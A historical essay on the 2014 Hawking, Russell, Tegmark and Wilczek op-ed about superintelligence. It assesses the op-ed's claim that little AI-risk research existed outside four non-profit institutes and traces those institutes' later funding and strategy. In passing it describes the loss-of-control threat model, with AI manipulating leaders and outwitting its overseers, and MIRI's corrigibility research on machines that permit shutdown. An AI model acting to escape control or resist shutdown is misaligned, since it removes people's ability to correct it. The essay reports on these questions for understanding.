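# The 2014 Hawking op-ed and its claim that little serious AI-risk research existed outside a few non-profit institutes

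## What the op-ed said, who wrote it and how it was received

In April 2014 the scientists Stephen Hawking, Stuart Russell, Max Tegmark and Frank Wilczek published an op-ed about the future of artificial intelligence (AI). They argued that machines far more capable than people at nearly all intellectual work (often called superintelligence) might one day exist, that people might be unable to control them, and that hardly anyone was preparing. Near the end they wrote that little serious research on AI risk went on outside non-profit institutes, and named four as examples. People have since overstated this claim, saying that nobody outside those four institutes studied the risks of AI in 2014.

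Hawking, a Cambridge cosmologist, was probably the most famous living scientist. Tegmark and Wilczek were physicists at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), and Wilczek had shared the 2004 Nobel Prize for work on the strong nuclear force. Only Russell, of the University of California, Berkeley, worked on AI. He and Peter Norvig had written the field's standard textbook, *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*.

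The op-ed was prompted by *Transcendence*, a Hollywood film that had just opened. Johnny Depp plays an AI professor who is shot by an anti-AI terrorist. Before he dies, his colleagues upload his brain into a quantum computer. As Russell retold the plot to the writer Martin Ford in the interview *Stuart J. Russell*, the combination becomes a superintelligent entity that threatens to take over the world.

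### The four institutes in May 2014

Two of the four institutes belonged to universities. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose book *Superintelligence* was about to come out, had founded the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) at Oxford in 2005. The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) at Cambridge was still getting started. The philosopher Huw Price, the astronomer Martin Rees and Jaan Tallinn, one of the engineers behind Skype, had founded it in 2012. An existential risk is a risk of human extinction, or of permanent and drastic damage to humanity's future. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an independent charity in Berkeley, did mathematical work on how to build a superintelligent machine whose goals would be safe for people. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught researcher, had co-founded it in 2000 under another name.

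The Future of Life Institute (FLI), which the op-ed named as an example of a place doing serious research, was only a few weeks old when the op-ed appeared. In *Life 3.0*, Tegmark (2017) recounts how he set it up in spring 2014 with his wife Meia Chita-Tegmark, the physicist Anthony Aguirre, the Harvard graduate student Viktoriya Krakovna and Tallinn, who promised up to $100,000 a year. About thirty students, professors and others came to its first meeting, at Tegmark's house, on 15 March. The founders celebrated its incorporation on 23 May, three weeks after the op-ed's second appearance in print. Tegmark describes the op-ed as FLI's first project.

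### The argument, step by step

The authors began with the film. They wrote that it was tempting to dismiss the notion of highly intelligent machines as mere science fiction, but that doing so would be a mistake, "potentially our worst mistake ever". In the later version "ever" became "in history", and others repeated the phrase in that form, often changing its meaning. A blog post published by 5 May, *Stephen Hawking Warns Of Possible Dire Threat To Mankind* (2014), said that AI itself might be humanity's worst mistake. It quoted the passage almost word for word further down, so readers could see the error. A notice from the Future of Humanity Institute came closer, but it described the mistake as dismissing the *dangers* of advanced AI, whereas the authors had warned against dismissing the whole idea, including the benefits.

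They wrote that AI research was moving fast, and cited self-driving cars, a computer that had won the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, and the phone assistants Siri, Google Now and Cortana. They called these symptoms of an "IT arms race" that rested on unprecedented investment and a maturing theory, and expected advances in the coming decades to dwarf them. They did not argue against building AI. They wrote that everything civilisation has to offer is a product of human intelligence. If AI tools magnified that intelligence, nobody could predict the results, though most people would hope for an end to war, disease and poverty. They thought the creation of AI would be the biggest event in human history and might also be the last.

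The authors then described the risks, starting with the nearest. In the near term, armies were considering weapons that choose and attack targets by themselves, and the authors noted that the United Nations and Human Rights Watch had advocated a treaty to ban them. In the medium term, they wrote, AI might bring both great wealth and great dislocation to the economy. They relied here on *The Second Machine Age*, a book by the economist Erik Brynjolfsson and his MIT colleague Andrew McAfee.

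The authors gave the most space to the long term. They began by arguing that no law of physics prevents anyone from arranging particles so that they compute better than the particles in a human brain. This shows that such machines are possible, but not when they might be built or how likely that is. The authors then turned to an idea from the British mathematician Irving Good, who in 1965 had imagined a machine that could far surpass any person at every intellectual activity. Since designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design a better one, which could design a better one again, until human intelligence was far behind. Good called this an intelligence explosion, and the science fiction writer Vernor Vinge later called it a "singularity". The argument works only if each round of improvement makes the next one achievable reasonably soon, which nobody had shown.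 The authors were careful to write only that machines "could" improve themselves in this way.

If this happened, the authors could imagine machines outsmarting financial markets, out-inventing human researchers, manipulating human leaders and developing weapons that people could not even understand. The op-ed's central distinction is that the short-term impact of AI depends on who controls it, while "the long-term impact depends on whether it can be controlled at all". This second worry is now usually called loss of control.

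The authors wrote that experts were not doing everything possible about AI. They compared the situation to a superior alien civilisation sending word that it would arrive in a few decades. People would be unlikely to reply that the aliens should call when they got here and that someone would leave the lights on, but the authors wrote that this was more or less what was happening with AI.

The alien comparison makes waiting look absurd, partly by assuming what was in dispute. The aliens have announced their arrival, whereas AI researchers disagreed about whether and when human-level machines would come. In a poll of researchers at FLI's Puerto Rico conference in January 2015, the median guess was 2055, according to Tegmark, and some guessed hundreds of years or more. "A few decades" fairly described the middle of that range, but it left out the doubters, and the poll covered only people who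 had chosen to attend.

Only after the aliens did the authors make their claim about research. They gave no figures and cited no survey of the field.

### Two published texts

The first version appeared on the Huffington Post, now HuffPost, as *Transcending Complacency on Superintelligent Machines* (2014). The exact day is uncertain, but it was on or very near the weekend of 18 to 20 April. The authors wrote that the film *Transcendence* "debuts this weekend", and it opened in American cinemas on Friday 18 April. Bloggers were quoting the piece by Tuesday 22 April, one in a post titled *We should take Skynet seriously*. The second version, *Transcendence Looks at the Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (2014), ran in the British newspaper The Independent on Thursday 1 May.

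Most of the changes between the two versions are trivial. In the later one, the film is "playing in cinemas", the aliens send a message instead of a text message, and CSER has its correct name instead of "Cambridge Center for Existential Risk". The closing appeal, first addressed to everyone, "not only scientists, industrialists and generals", is now addressed to all of us.

One change affects the claim itself. In the HuffPost version, the authors wrote that little serious research into "these issues" went on outside "small non-profit institutes such as" the four. The Independent's later version omits "small". The earlier claim is stronger because it covers more organisations. A large university department or a big think tank is not a "small non-profit institute", but a generous reader could count either as a "non-profit institute", since most universities and many think tanks are non-profit.

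Both versions introduce the four institutes with "such as", which makes them examples and rules out the popular retelling. Finding a fifth non-profit institute that worked on AI risk in 2014 would therefore not refute the claim. Refuting it would require finding a substantial body of research in companies, governments or ordinary academic departments. Even then, the authors could defend the claim, because they wrote "little" rather than "none" and which research counts as "serious" is a matter of judgement.

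### What "these issues" might mean

How much research would count against the claim depends on what the authors meant by "these issues", which they did not specify. The narrowest reading is loss of control. The passage on long-term risks ends with that concern, and it is the point of the alien story. A somewhat wider reading covers all the long-term risks, including people using a superintelligent machine to dominate others. The widest covers every risk in the op-ed, including autonomous weapons and lost jobs.

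The widest reading, which would include research on weapons and jobs, fits poorly with the rest of the op-ed. A few paragraphs earlier, the authors had named the United Nations and Human Rights Watch on weapons and a book by two MIT researchers on jobs, so they are unlikely to have thought that nobody serious worked on either. The sentence also opens with "the best or worst thing" ever to happen to humanity, which would be a strange way to describe unemployment.

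In *Life 3.0*, Tegmark wrote that research on concerns like Russell's, about whether the arrival of human-level AI would go well, had mainly been done by a handful of independent thinkers who were not professional AI researchers, and he named Yudkowsky, Bostrom and Michael Vassar. This is an interested party's recollection from three years later, but it also suggests that at least one of the four had the long-term questions in mind. The op-ed's text is consistent with either of the two narrower readings. A hostile reader could still insist on the widest one, because the op-ed lists all these risks together and then refers to "these issues" without limiting the phrase.

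### The authors' ties to the institutes they named

Tegmark had co-founded FLI. He, Hawking and Russell also sat on CSER's advisory board, as Marie-France Moss (2014) reported on the website of Cambridge's philosophy faculty on 6 May. CSER called the three its advisors when it publicised the op-ed. Hawking was a founding member of FLI's scientific advisory board, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Stephen Hawking in Memoriam*. Russell and Wilczek reportedly sat on it too, and Wilczek had been involved in FLI's early plans.

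The author notes in The Independent and in the HuffPost version list academic posts, prizes and books, but not these connections. Cambridge advertised the connections within a week, so nobody was hiding them, but a reader who saw the four names in the op-ed's final paragraph could not tell that the authors were recommending their own organisations.

The claim may still be true. People who advise such institutes are better placed than most to know who else works in the field, and anyone can check the claim against the publications and budgets of the time. But the op-ed is weaker evidence for it because its authors had a reason to want these institutes noticed and chose examples they had ties to. Tegmark says openly that FLI's first major goal was to make AI safety research mainstream, and that the op-ed was meant to draw attention to the issue and make it harder to ignore.

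### Who wrote it

Hawking got most of the credit. The Independent's editors began the headline with his name, put his picture above the text, and mentioned "a group of leading scientists" only in the line below the headline. FHI's notice named no other author. It also said Hawking was "citing work done by" FHI, although the op-ed only listed the institute. The trade magazine Electronic Design was more accurate. It used the title *Stephen Hawking and coauthors warn of AI danger* and named all four authors.

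According to Tegmark, Wilczek proposed writing an op-ed when FLI's founders and guests were discussing what to do first. Tegmark then recruited Hawking, whom he knew, and Russell, whom he had not yet met. The op-ed went through many edits, and then The New York Times and many other American newspapers turned it down. Tegmark posted it on his Huffington Post blog, and Arianna Huffington, the site's founder, wrote back that she was thrilled and would put it at the top of the front page.

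Russell told Ford a different story. National Public Radio had called him about the film while he was living in Paris, where it was not yet showing. He saw it in a Boston cinema during a stopover on the way back from a conference in Iceland, and "we wrote an article" that was on the surface a film review. The two accounts are hard to reconcile. If the film opened on 18 April and the text was online by the 22nd at the latest, the drafting, many edits and string of rejections could not all have happened after Russell saw the film on release. Tegmark's order of events is more likely for the first version. Russell may have been thinking of the revision for The Independent, or have confused two memories.

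Neither man says who wrote the first draft. At least one reader guessed in May 2014 that Tegmark had done the writing, because an earlier piece of his was so similar in content and style. Tegmark's role as organiser makes that plausible but doesn't confirm it.

### First reactions

The general public seems to have shown little interest in the op-ed. In *What's the big deal with artificial intelligence?*, published on the bioethics news site BioEdge, Symons wrote that the article had received "only modest attention" despite running in two major publications. Symons pointed to James Hamblin of The Atlantic, who suggested that people were not concerned about anything so abstract, and quoted someone who already had a hundred thousand worries: "Do I seriously need to add to that a singularity?"

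Tegmark remembered it quite differently, writing in his book that the front-page placement set off a burst of press attention to AI safety that lasted until the end of 2014. Symons wrote while the article was still recent, whereas Tegmark wrote three years later about his own campaign, so Symons is the better witness for the first weeks. The two may also be describing different periods, since much of the coverage Tegmark had in mind came later in 2014.

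The op-ed excited people who already worried about AI. On an online forum where they had argued about the subject for years, one commenter called it the biggest endorsement the cause had yet received. Russell's name impressed them most. Another commenter admitted to being startled by it, and gave little weight to the physicists because they were well outside their field, whereas Russell was a respected AI researcher. Some wished the piece had appeared in a more respectable outlet than the Huffington Post, and one was sorry that Norvig, Russell's textbook co-author, had not signed. One reader complained that it contained too little argument to persuade anyone who was not already concerned. Someone else replied that it was an argument from authority, and could hardly have been anything more in six paragraphs for a general audience.

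## How much AI-risk research existed in 2014

In February 2017, Seb Farquhar added up what organisations had spent each year on AI safety research, meaning work to prevent severe harm from advanced AI. The totals, published in AI Impacts' guest post *Changes in funding in the AI safety field* (2017), are the most useful count of AI-risk research in 2014. Farquhar found that FHI and MIRI had done almost all of the work that year and had spent $1.75 million on it, about $0.95 million at MIRI and $0.80 million at FHI.

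### Inside the four institutes

Farquhar counted organisations that were explicitly trying to reduce existential risk from superintelligence, based on their own descriptions or on what people in the field said. If an organisation also did other work, Farquhar used its list of projects to estimate the share that went to AI safety. Farquhar left out near-term policy. The count also excluded mainstream computer science on verification (checking that a system does what its designers intended) and control, because Farquhar found it hard to judge which of that work was relevant or what it cost.

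These exclusions matter because mainstream computer science is the obvious place to look for research outside the non-profits. Farquhar's figure shows that FHI and MIRI dominated the community of people who thought of themselves as working on AI safety, but not how much relevant work other people did. FLI funded the project behind the study, but the result hardly makes FLI look good, since Farquhar recorded no FLI spending in 2014.

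The charity evaluator GiveWell drew a similar picture in August 2015. *Potential risks from advanced artificial intelligence* lists a budget of about $1 million for FHI in 2013 and revenue of $1,237,557 for MIRI in 2014. It has no figures for CSER or FLI, which were too new, and FLI described itself as run by volunteers. FHI's budget was £700,000, or nearly $1.2 million at the exchange rate of the time, which brings the total for FHI and MIRI to about $2.4 million. That total covers everything the two institutes did, so it is an upper limit on their funding for AI-risk research. All of these numbers come from the institutes' own statements, but no plausible error in them would make the field large.

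CSER had not yet started its research, though its founders and advisers held workshops and talked to policymakers. Its project manager, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, described its situation a week before The Independent ran the op-ed, in an interview published as *A conversation with Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh on 24 April 2014* (Beckstead 2014). CSER's first priority was to raise enough money to begin. A large application to the European Research Council had narrowly failed, and the centre was funded by £60,000 from Tallinn, some of it already spent, and another £24,000. All three founders had other full-time jobs.

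The op-ed named four institutes, but two of them, FHI and MIRI, did most of the AI-risk research, and both were small. Ó hÉigeartaigh told Beckstead, who also worked at FHI, that FHI had nine researchers, and named six people there who had made progress on AI risk in recent years. MIRI began 2014 with one full-time technical researcher, according to its *2014 review* (2015), and had three by April, according to its *2013 in Review* (2014). That makes roughly ten people across the two institutes, several of whom also had other work.

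FHI mostly studied strategy: how advanced AI might arrive, what could go wrong, and what people could do in advance. Its main product was Bostrom's *Superintelligence*. FHI researchers also tested famous old predictions about AI and found them poor, especially the optimistic ones. But the institute also worked on many other subjects, including human enhancement, population ethics and systemic risk. Only Bostrom and his colleague Daniel Dewey could work almost entirely on what they thought most important, because the others had to satisfy their funders.

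MIRI worked on mathematical problems. One concerned a machine that acts only when it can prove that the action is safe. Before building a successor that reasons by the same rules, the machine must prove that whatever the successor proves is true. The logician Martin Löb showed that if a formal system can prove the statement "if P is provable, then P is true", it can already prove P. A system that could prove this statement for every P could therefore prove anything, including falsehoods. So the machine can approve only successors with weaker rules than its own, and each generation would be weaker than the last. MIRI looked for ways around this. It also worked on "corrigibility", the problem of designing a machine that lets people correct it or switch it off even when this would prevent it from reaching its goal.

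MIRI counted 14 technical papers and reports in 2014. Farquhar noted that its programme put little emphasis on deep learning, the method behind today's leading AI systems.

### Outside the institutes

GiveWell was already looking into AI risk before the op-ed appeared, and it interviewed three AI professors between February and April 2014. It spoke to Russell seven weeks before the first version of the op-ed went online. *A conversation with Stuart Russell on February 28, 2014* (GiveWell, 2014) records a view close to the op-ed's: "There is little research on AI risks now." Russell knew of some other efforts but thought them limited. The US Air Force had a programme on testing and verifying autonomous systems, which he expected to focus on the next generation of military craft and weapons. The Artificial General Intelligence Society, a group interested in machines with general abilities like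 a person's, discussed risk only in broad terms. Russell already advised CSER, so his view is not independent evidence for the claim he later signed.

Tom Mitchell, who chaired the machine learning department at Carnegie Mellon University, is a useful source because he had no apparent reason to promote the institutes. In GiveWell's *A conversation with Tom Mitchell on February 19, 2014* (2014), he doubted that advanced AI would be a significant concern in the next 20 to 40 years, and worried more about computer viruses and privacy. He still thought AI researchers should give the question at least a little thought, and said there was "little focused discussion of these issues". The one exception he mentioned was a panel held five years earlier by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), the field's main scientific society.

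In 1967, the AI pioneer Ray Solomonoff called for many people to think hard about the dangers of AI before they arose, as Dowe recalls in *Is Stephen Hawking right to worry about artificial intelligence?* The AAAI panel of 2008–09 was probably the most prominent attempt by mainstream AI researchers to consider the question together. Eric Horvitz of Microsoft, then the society's president, convened the panel and co-chaired it with Bart Selman of Cornell University. It had 25 members, including Mitchell, according to AAAI's *Asilomar Meeting on Long-Term AI Futures*. They talked by email and phone for several months and met in California in February 2009.

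One of the panel's three groups considered the long-term question, while the other two covered nearer-term problems and law and ethics. Horvitz and Selman (2009), in *AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures*, reported overall scepticism about an intelligence explosion and large-scale loss of control. The group wanted experts to tell the public how unlikely such outcomes were. It also recommended more research on how to understand and verify the behaviour of complex systems, and some members wanted a better definition of "intelligence explosion". Russell told GiveWell that the panel had mainly concluded that the technology was too far off to worry about, but his summary leaves out these recommendations.

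The panel shows that leading AI researchers had thought about loss of control, but not that they went on to study it. In a later talk, *Intelligence Explosion*, Selman recalled that members had seen "no high urgency for immediate action". *One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence* (Horvitz, 2014) describes a long-running Stanford study that grew out of the panel, but the study started too late to count as existing research in the spring of 2014.

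Some individual academics worked directly on the long-term risks. Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, and Kaj Sotala of MIRI wrote a long survey of proposed responses, *Responses to catastrophic AGI risk* (2014). (AGI is artificial general intelligence.) A physics journal received it on 15 April 2014, days before the op-ed, and published it that December. Yampolskiy also contributed to a special journal issue on the risks of AGI, which Müller edited and which went online in June. Seven of its nine papers came from people outside the four institutes. One author argued that even a chess-playing machine could become dangerous if it started acquiring resources to win. Another proposed a design for an AI meant to keep its original, benevolent goals as it grew more intelligent.

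This journal issue is the best evidence of an independent literature, but it was small and depended on the institutes. The papers came from a 2012 conference, organised by FHI, that accepted 11 of 39 submissions, as Müller wrote in the issue's editorial, *Risks of general artificial intelligence* (2014).

The Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, an American think tank, also studied AI among other dangers. Farquhar described it as much smaller than FHI and recorded no AI spending by it in 2014. It was a non-profit institute like the four the op-ed named, so its work is consistent with the op-ed's claim. Farquhar also recorded no safety spending in 2014 by any company, including DeepMind, the London AI company that Google had bought that January. The first entry for DeepMind is $0.4 million in 2015. The company figures were rough guesses based partly on conversations with researchers. They could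 easily leave out someone at DeepMind who thought about safety part of the time, but are unlikely to leave out a team.

Machine ethics, the study of how to build machines that act on moral principles, was an established subject by 2014. Wallach and Allen wrote about the AAAI panel on their machine ethics blog, in *More on the AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures* (2009), and published a book on machine ethics the same year. In *AI safety*, Juric, Sandic and Brcic (2020) searched databases of academic papers and found that work on AI ethics had grown steadily since 2003 and much faster since 2010. Most of this work concerned present or near-term systems. They found no significant amount of work on AI policy before 2018. Their searches covered fairness and privacy as well as longer-term topics, and missed most work published only on blogs, so their results reflect the academic mainstream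 better than they reflect groups like MIRI.

The hardest work to classify is mainstream research on keeping autonomous systems safe. Tom Dietterich of Oregon State University, another member of the AAAI panel, described some of it in GiveWell's *A conversation with Tom Dietterich on April 28th, 2014* (2014), between the op-ed's two publications. The military had paid for research on machines that work alone but consult a person about difficult decisions. The main problem is getting the machine to recognise that a decision is difficult. Dietterich was working on a related problem, giving machines a model of their own competence so that they avoid situations they can't handle. At the University of Washington, Oren Etzioni and Dan Weld had studied the difficulty of giving robots a rule against harming people, which would require a robot to work out whether an action might harm someone indirectly.

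Dietterich said that AI researchers considered such work legitimate, but that funding agencies were less interested in it than in making AI systems more capable. Some areas had very few academic papers. *A Systematic Literature Review about the impact of Artificial Intelligence* (2019), which covers the safety of autonomous vehicles, includes five papers from 2012 and none from 2013. Its narrow search will have missed a lot of robotics research. Nobody seems to have estimated total spending on the whole area.

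The table shows which of this work counts against the op-ed's claim, depending on what its authors meant by "these issues".

| Work | Loss of control only | All long-term risks | Every risk in the op-ed |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAAI panel | Slightly: one group, five years earlier | Slightly | Yes |
| Yampolskiy and other academics | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Global Catastrophic Risk Institute | No: a non-profit institute | No | No |
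| DeepMind | No recorded spending | No recorded spending | No recorded spending |
| Machine ethics | Rarely | Sometimes | Yes |
| Verification and control | Disputed | Disputed | Yes |

### A rough comparison with public funding

The US National Science Foundation spent $184.87 million on its Information and Intelligent Systems division in 2014, according to AI Impacts' *Funding of AI Research*. Farquhar's figure of $1.75 million for AI safety is about 1% of that.

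This comparison is only rough. The NSF division had three programmes, and only one, Robust Intelligence, was mainly about AI. The others covered how people interact with computers and how to organise information. If Robust Intelligence received a third of the money, which is a guess, the proportion rises to nearly 3%. But the NSF figure leaves out military funders, other countries and companies such as Google, and including them would reduce the proportion to well below 1%. The comparison also counts none of the NSF-funded work as safety research, although some of it may have been the kind of work that Dietterich described.

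### Whether the wording excludes rival work

A critic could say that the claim is true only because of its wording. If "these issues" means losing control of a superintelligence, the claim excludes Dietterich's research on machines that recognise their limits, although that research clearly relates to control. If "serious" means taking superintelligence seriously, most of the AAAI panel is excluded too. That leaves mainly people who already agreed with the institutes, many of whom worked for them. Farquhar's count has the same problem, since it relies on people who identified with AI safety.

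GiveWell's overview gives this objection some support. Its scientific advisers, Dario Amodei and Jacob Steinhardt, listed research that might reduce the risk of losing control of AI. They wanted systems that could detect when their predictions might be badly wrong, that people could understand more easily, and that worked better in new conditions. Computer scientists were already working on problems like these in 2014, usually without mentioning superintelligence.

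But the mainstream researchers whom GiveWell interviewed did not claim that their field was dealing adequately with the long-term problem. Mitchell thought the danger was remote but still saw little focused discussion of it. Dietterich did safety research himself and saw no evidence that runaway self-improvement was likely, but he still said that these questions needed "much more investigation". Mainstream safety research also addressed a different problem from the op-ed. A machine that asks for help with hard decisions is useful if it keeps asking, whereas the op-ed's authors were worried about machines that could outwit the people in charge of them. These points are a good answer to the charge that the authors ignored a large rival field, but they don't show that the institutes' research was more useful, which Farquhar did not try to judge.

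Müller, who was at FHI, doubted "whether rigorous work is even possible at this point" and warned that the field's efforts might look more like theological speculation than science. Someone who shared his doubts could conclude that little "serious" research existed anywhere, including at the institutes.

If "these issues" means loss of control, the claim was accurate. Outside the non-profits, research came from a few academics, some of whom published with MIRI or through FHI's conference, and a panel that had finished its work five years earlier. The claim also holds for long-term risks in general, though there was slightly more outside research on these, mainly in machine ethics. If the phrase covers every risk in the op-ed, the claim was false, because research on AI ethics had been growing for a decade and the op-ed itself cited outside work on weapons and jobs.

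## What happened to the four institutes after the op-ed

When the op-ed appeared, FLI consisted of a few volunteers with very little money. Fifteen months later it was giving away about $7 million for AI safety research, and each of the other three institutes got a share.

### From the op-ed to the first grants

Bostrom's *Superintelligence* came out in Britain in July 2014 and in the United States that September. On 2 August Elon Musk, who ran Tesla and SpaceX, recommended it on Twitter and added that AI was "potentially more dangerous than nukes". In October he spoke about space travel at MIT for an hour, and when a student asked him about AI at the end, he answered that "we are summoning the demon". According to Tegmark, most news outlets reported nothing else from the event. On 2 December Hawking told the BBC that full artificial intelligence could end the human race, which was blunter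 than anything in the op-ed.

FLI spent the rest of 2014 preparing a conference for leading AI researchers. Tegmark expected them to be wary of outsiders raising a controversial topic, so FLI held it at a Puerto Rico beach resort in January 2015, made it free, barred journalists and called it "The Future of AI: Opportunities and Challenges". Tallinn paid for all of it. The 79 participants included the founders of DeepMind.

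Tegmark had contacted Musk after the August tweet. A few weeks later Musk agreed to join FLI's scientific advisory board, attend the conference and perhaps pay for a research programme. On 27 December he nearly backed out because he worried that such a programme would create a false sense of security while reckless researchers carried on. Tegmark persuaded him to go ahead. Musk then emailed to offer $5 million over three years, wondering whether to make it $10 million. He announced the gift at the conference on 4 January 2015 but did not give the amount, because SpaceX was about to launch a rocket and wanted no competing news. The public learned the amount on 15 January.

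By then FLI had also published an open letter calling for research on how to get the benefits of AI while avoiding its "pitfalls". Tegmark says that was the most alarming word in the letter. In *Scientists urge artificial intelligence safety focus* (2015), the news agency AFP listed autonomous weapons, the legal liability of self-driving cars and loss of control among the letter's concerns. More than 8,600 people had signed by the end of the year. GiveWell could not tell how many meant to endorse research on loss of control in particular.

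A longer document set out the research that the letter called for, and Russell, Dewey and Tegmark (2015) published a version of it in AAAI's magazine as *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence*. They covered jobs, law and computer security as well as long-term problems, including MIRI's work on corrigibility. They compared long-term safety research to home insurance, which is worth buying even if the house will probably never burn down, so a modest investment makes sense as long as the chance of very capable AI is not negligible. This is a better argument than the op-ed's story about the aliens because it doesn't assume that very capable AI is coming.

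FLI then invited researchers to apply for Musk's money. *Future of Life Institute grant* (2015), by the charity evaluator GiveWell, called this the field's first formal request for proposals. About 300 researchers and teams applied, asking for $105 million in total, and FLI announced 37 winners on 1 July 2015. Musk's gift covered up to $6 million of this round, and the Open Philanthropy Project, a grant-maker then closely tied to GiveWell, added $1,186,000. FLI's *2015 Annual Report* (2016) puts the total awarded at $7.1 million, but the awards it lists add up to $6.7 million. FLI's *2015 AI Safety Grant Program* gives the total as $6.5 million.

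The largest grant, $1.5 million, went to a joint research centre run by FHI and CSER. MIRI received $250,000, and $49,310 went to AI Impacts, then a MIRI project. Together these grants made up a little over a quarter of the money, which was the first large sum for AI safety research. Most of the rest went to university researchers outside the four institutes, including some whose earlier work had been on the edge of the field. Dietterich received $200,000 to study how an AI system can detect situations its designers did not anticipate. Weld received the same amount to work on machines that avoid harmful side effects when they plan.

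Russell received $342,727, the most for any single research project. He had co-written the op-ed, helped to organise the conference and drafted the research priorities. A panel of AI professors and other researchers chose the winners, and Open Philanthropy staff who attended its final meeting were happy with the decisions. But those staff had ties to the applicants too. GiveWell disclosed that two of its analysts shared a house with MIRI's executive director. The field was so small that few people who knew the work well would have had no ties to the applicants.

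GiveWell also had complaints. FLI had advised finalists that proposals under $100,000 were more likely to succeed, and some strong applicants from leading institutions withdrew. GiveWell suspected this was partly why few of the funded projects dealt with deep learning.

### How much of this the op-ed caused

Tegmark makes the strongest claim for the op-ed, crediting it with a wave of publicity that included Musk, Bill Gates and other technology leaders. But Musk's August tweet was about Bostrom's book, and Tegmark says this tweet brought Musk to FLI's attention. Musk never mentions the op-ed in Tegmark's account of their dealings. There is no direct evidence that Musk had read it or that it persuaded any other donor.

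The open letter repeats, almost word for word, the op-ed's passage on what AI could achieve by magnifying human intelligence. The main difference is that the letter drops the hope of ending war and describes an end to disease and poverty as merely "not unfathomable". Russell and Tegmark worked on both texts, so they were probably reusing their own sentences. Thousands of people signed the letter, but its overlap with the op-ed doesn't show that the op-ed had changed their minds.

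The op-ed may have mattered more through the people it brought together. Tegmark and Russell first met in person in a Paris café in June 2014, after writing it, and Russell then joined FLI in planning the conference. Tegmark credits him with making it possible to recruit AI leaders from universities and companies, including Demis Hassabis of DeepMind, to the organising committee. Without Russell, a conference run by physicists and students would have found it harder to attract AI researchers. He and Tegmark might well have met without the op-ed, since both advised CSER and Russell was already speaking publicly about the risks of AI.

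Other accounts from the time credit later events. The Future of Life Institute wrote in its annual report that the Puerto Rico conference "started it all". The University of Oxford's *Elon Musk funds Oxford and Cambridge University research* (2015) linked FHI's growth to *Superintelligence*, which Musk and Gates had both endorsed. Farquhar also dated the field's growth from the book. The op-ed had little to do with Open Philanthropy's funding, because GiveWell was already interested in AI risk. GiveWell paused its work on the subject when it learned of the conference, sent people to it, and resumed the work afterwards.

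FLI has given two versions of why Musk donated. Kumar (2015), in *New International Grants Program Jump-Starts Research to Ensure AI Remains Beneficial*, wrote that the wide agreement behind the open letter led him to fund the programme. If Tegmark's dates are right, Musk made his offer a week before anyone at the conference signed the letter. Tegmark's order of events is more convincing because he quotes the email. But the prospect of winning over AI researchers did matter to Musk, because Tegmark had used it to persuade him on the phone.

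This evidence suggests the op-ed had only a small effect. Without it, Musk would probably still have read Bostrom's book and Tegmark would probably still have called him, though the conference might have been less impressive.

### FLI: from volunteers to a wealthy advocacy group

In 2015 FLI spent $2.9 million, 89% of it on AI research grants and 3% on outreach. Its leaders worked unpaid. GiveWell thought it somewhat risky to rely entirely on volunteers, and noted that FLI had no public relations professional to handle the press interest in the grants.

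In 2015 FLI also worked with Russell and others on an open letter calling for a ban on offensive autonomous weapons, which more than 22,000 people signed. In January 2017 it held a second conference, at Asilomar in California, where participants agreed on 23 principles for AI, each supported by at least 90% of those present. One is that people should plan for existential risks from AI and work to reduce them in proportion to their expected impact. Tegmark thought the participants in Puerto Rico two years earlier could never have adopted such language.

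In 2021, Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, gave FLI cryptocurrency. The online encyclopedia entry *Max Tegmark* values the gift at $665 million, more than 200 times what FLI had spent in 2015. FLI may have raised less in cash than this paper value, since selling a large holding of a cryptocurrency tends to push down its price.

Since then FLI has become best known for advocacy. In March 2023 it published an open letter asking AI companies to pause training their most powerful systems for at least six months. In October 2025 it published a poll in which three-quarters of American adults wanted strong regulation of AI development. In March 2026 Florida's governor told state agencies to work with FLI on training crisis counsellors and on a form for reporting harm from AI companion apps, neither of which has much to do with superintelligence.

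According to the description of FLI below Kumar's announcement, it now has more than 35 full-time staff in the United States and Europe. The description also calls FLI the world's oldest AI think tank, although MIRI is 14 years older. FLI still supports research, mostly through grants to people outside the institute.

### MIRI: from mathematics to public warnings

MIRI used its 2015 grant to continue its mathematical work. In its proposal, which the Future of Life Institute published, MIRI compared this work to Konstantin Tsiolkovsky working out the equation for a rocket's motion in 1903, long before anyone could reach space. MIRI hoped that simple models of powerful AI would be similarly useful. One aim was to improve its models of corrigibility.

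MIRI then grew well beyond its 2014 size. Its annual spending peaked at $7.7 million in 2020, when its staff was largest, and fell to $5.4 million in 2022. In an appeal to donors, MIRI (2025) wrote that technical research had been its main focus until about 2022. In January 2024 it announced its new strategy of warning the public and policymakers and working out how governments could stop the race to superintelligence.

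The change followed from pessimism about the problem MIRI had spent two decades on. In their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, MIRI's president, argue that if anyone builds a superintelligence with anything like present techniques, everyone on Earth will die. The book reached seventh place on the New York Times nonfiction list. MIRI's researchers also drafted an international agreement to halt the development of superintelligence. Several members of the US Congress told MIRI that the book had influenced their thinking, but MIRI considered it too early to judge the book's effect.

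MIRI expected to spend about $7.1 million in 2025, roughly seven times what Farquhar recorded for it in 2014. It expected to end the year with $10 million in reserve. For 2026 its middle estimate was $8 million. About $3.2 million of that was for outreach and $2.3 million for research, but MIRI counts most of its policy work as research. It described its remaining technical work on AI safety only as "a small amount".

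MIRI has found it harder to raise money. Large gifts in 2020 and 2021 had let it go six years without a fundraising campaign. At the end of 2025 it sought $6 million and raised just over $1.8 million. Even if it received another $1.6 million in matching funds, the total was little more than half its target. MIRI had said beforehand that it did not know how many of its old donors would support its new work.

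### FHI: growth and closure

The University of Oxford said the 2015 grant was meant to make FHI the largest institute in the world working on the long-term prospect of machines smarter than people. This was a modest goal because the other institutes were so small. FHI had been mostly philosophers in 2014, but it now advertised for computer scientists, machine learning researchers and policy analysts. The expansion continued for several years, and in 2018 Open Philanthropy recommended a grant of up to about £13 million over three years, much of which depended on FHI finding suitable people to hire.

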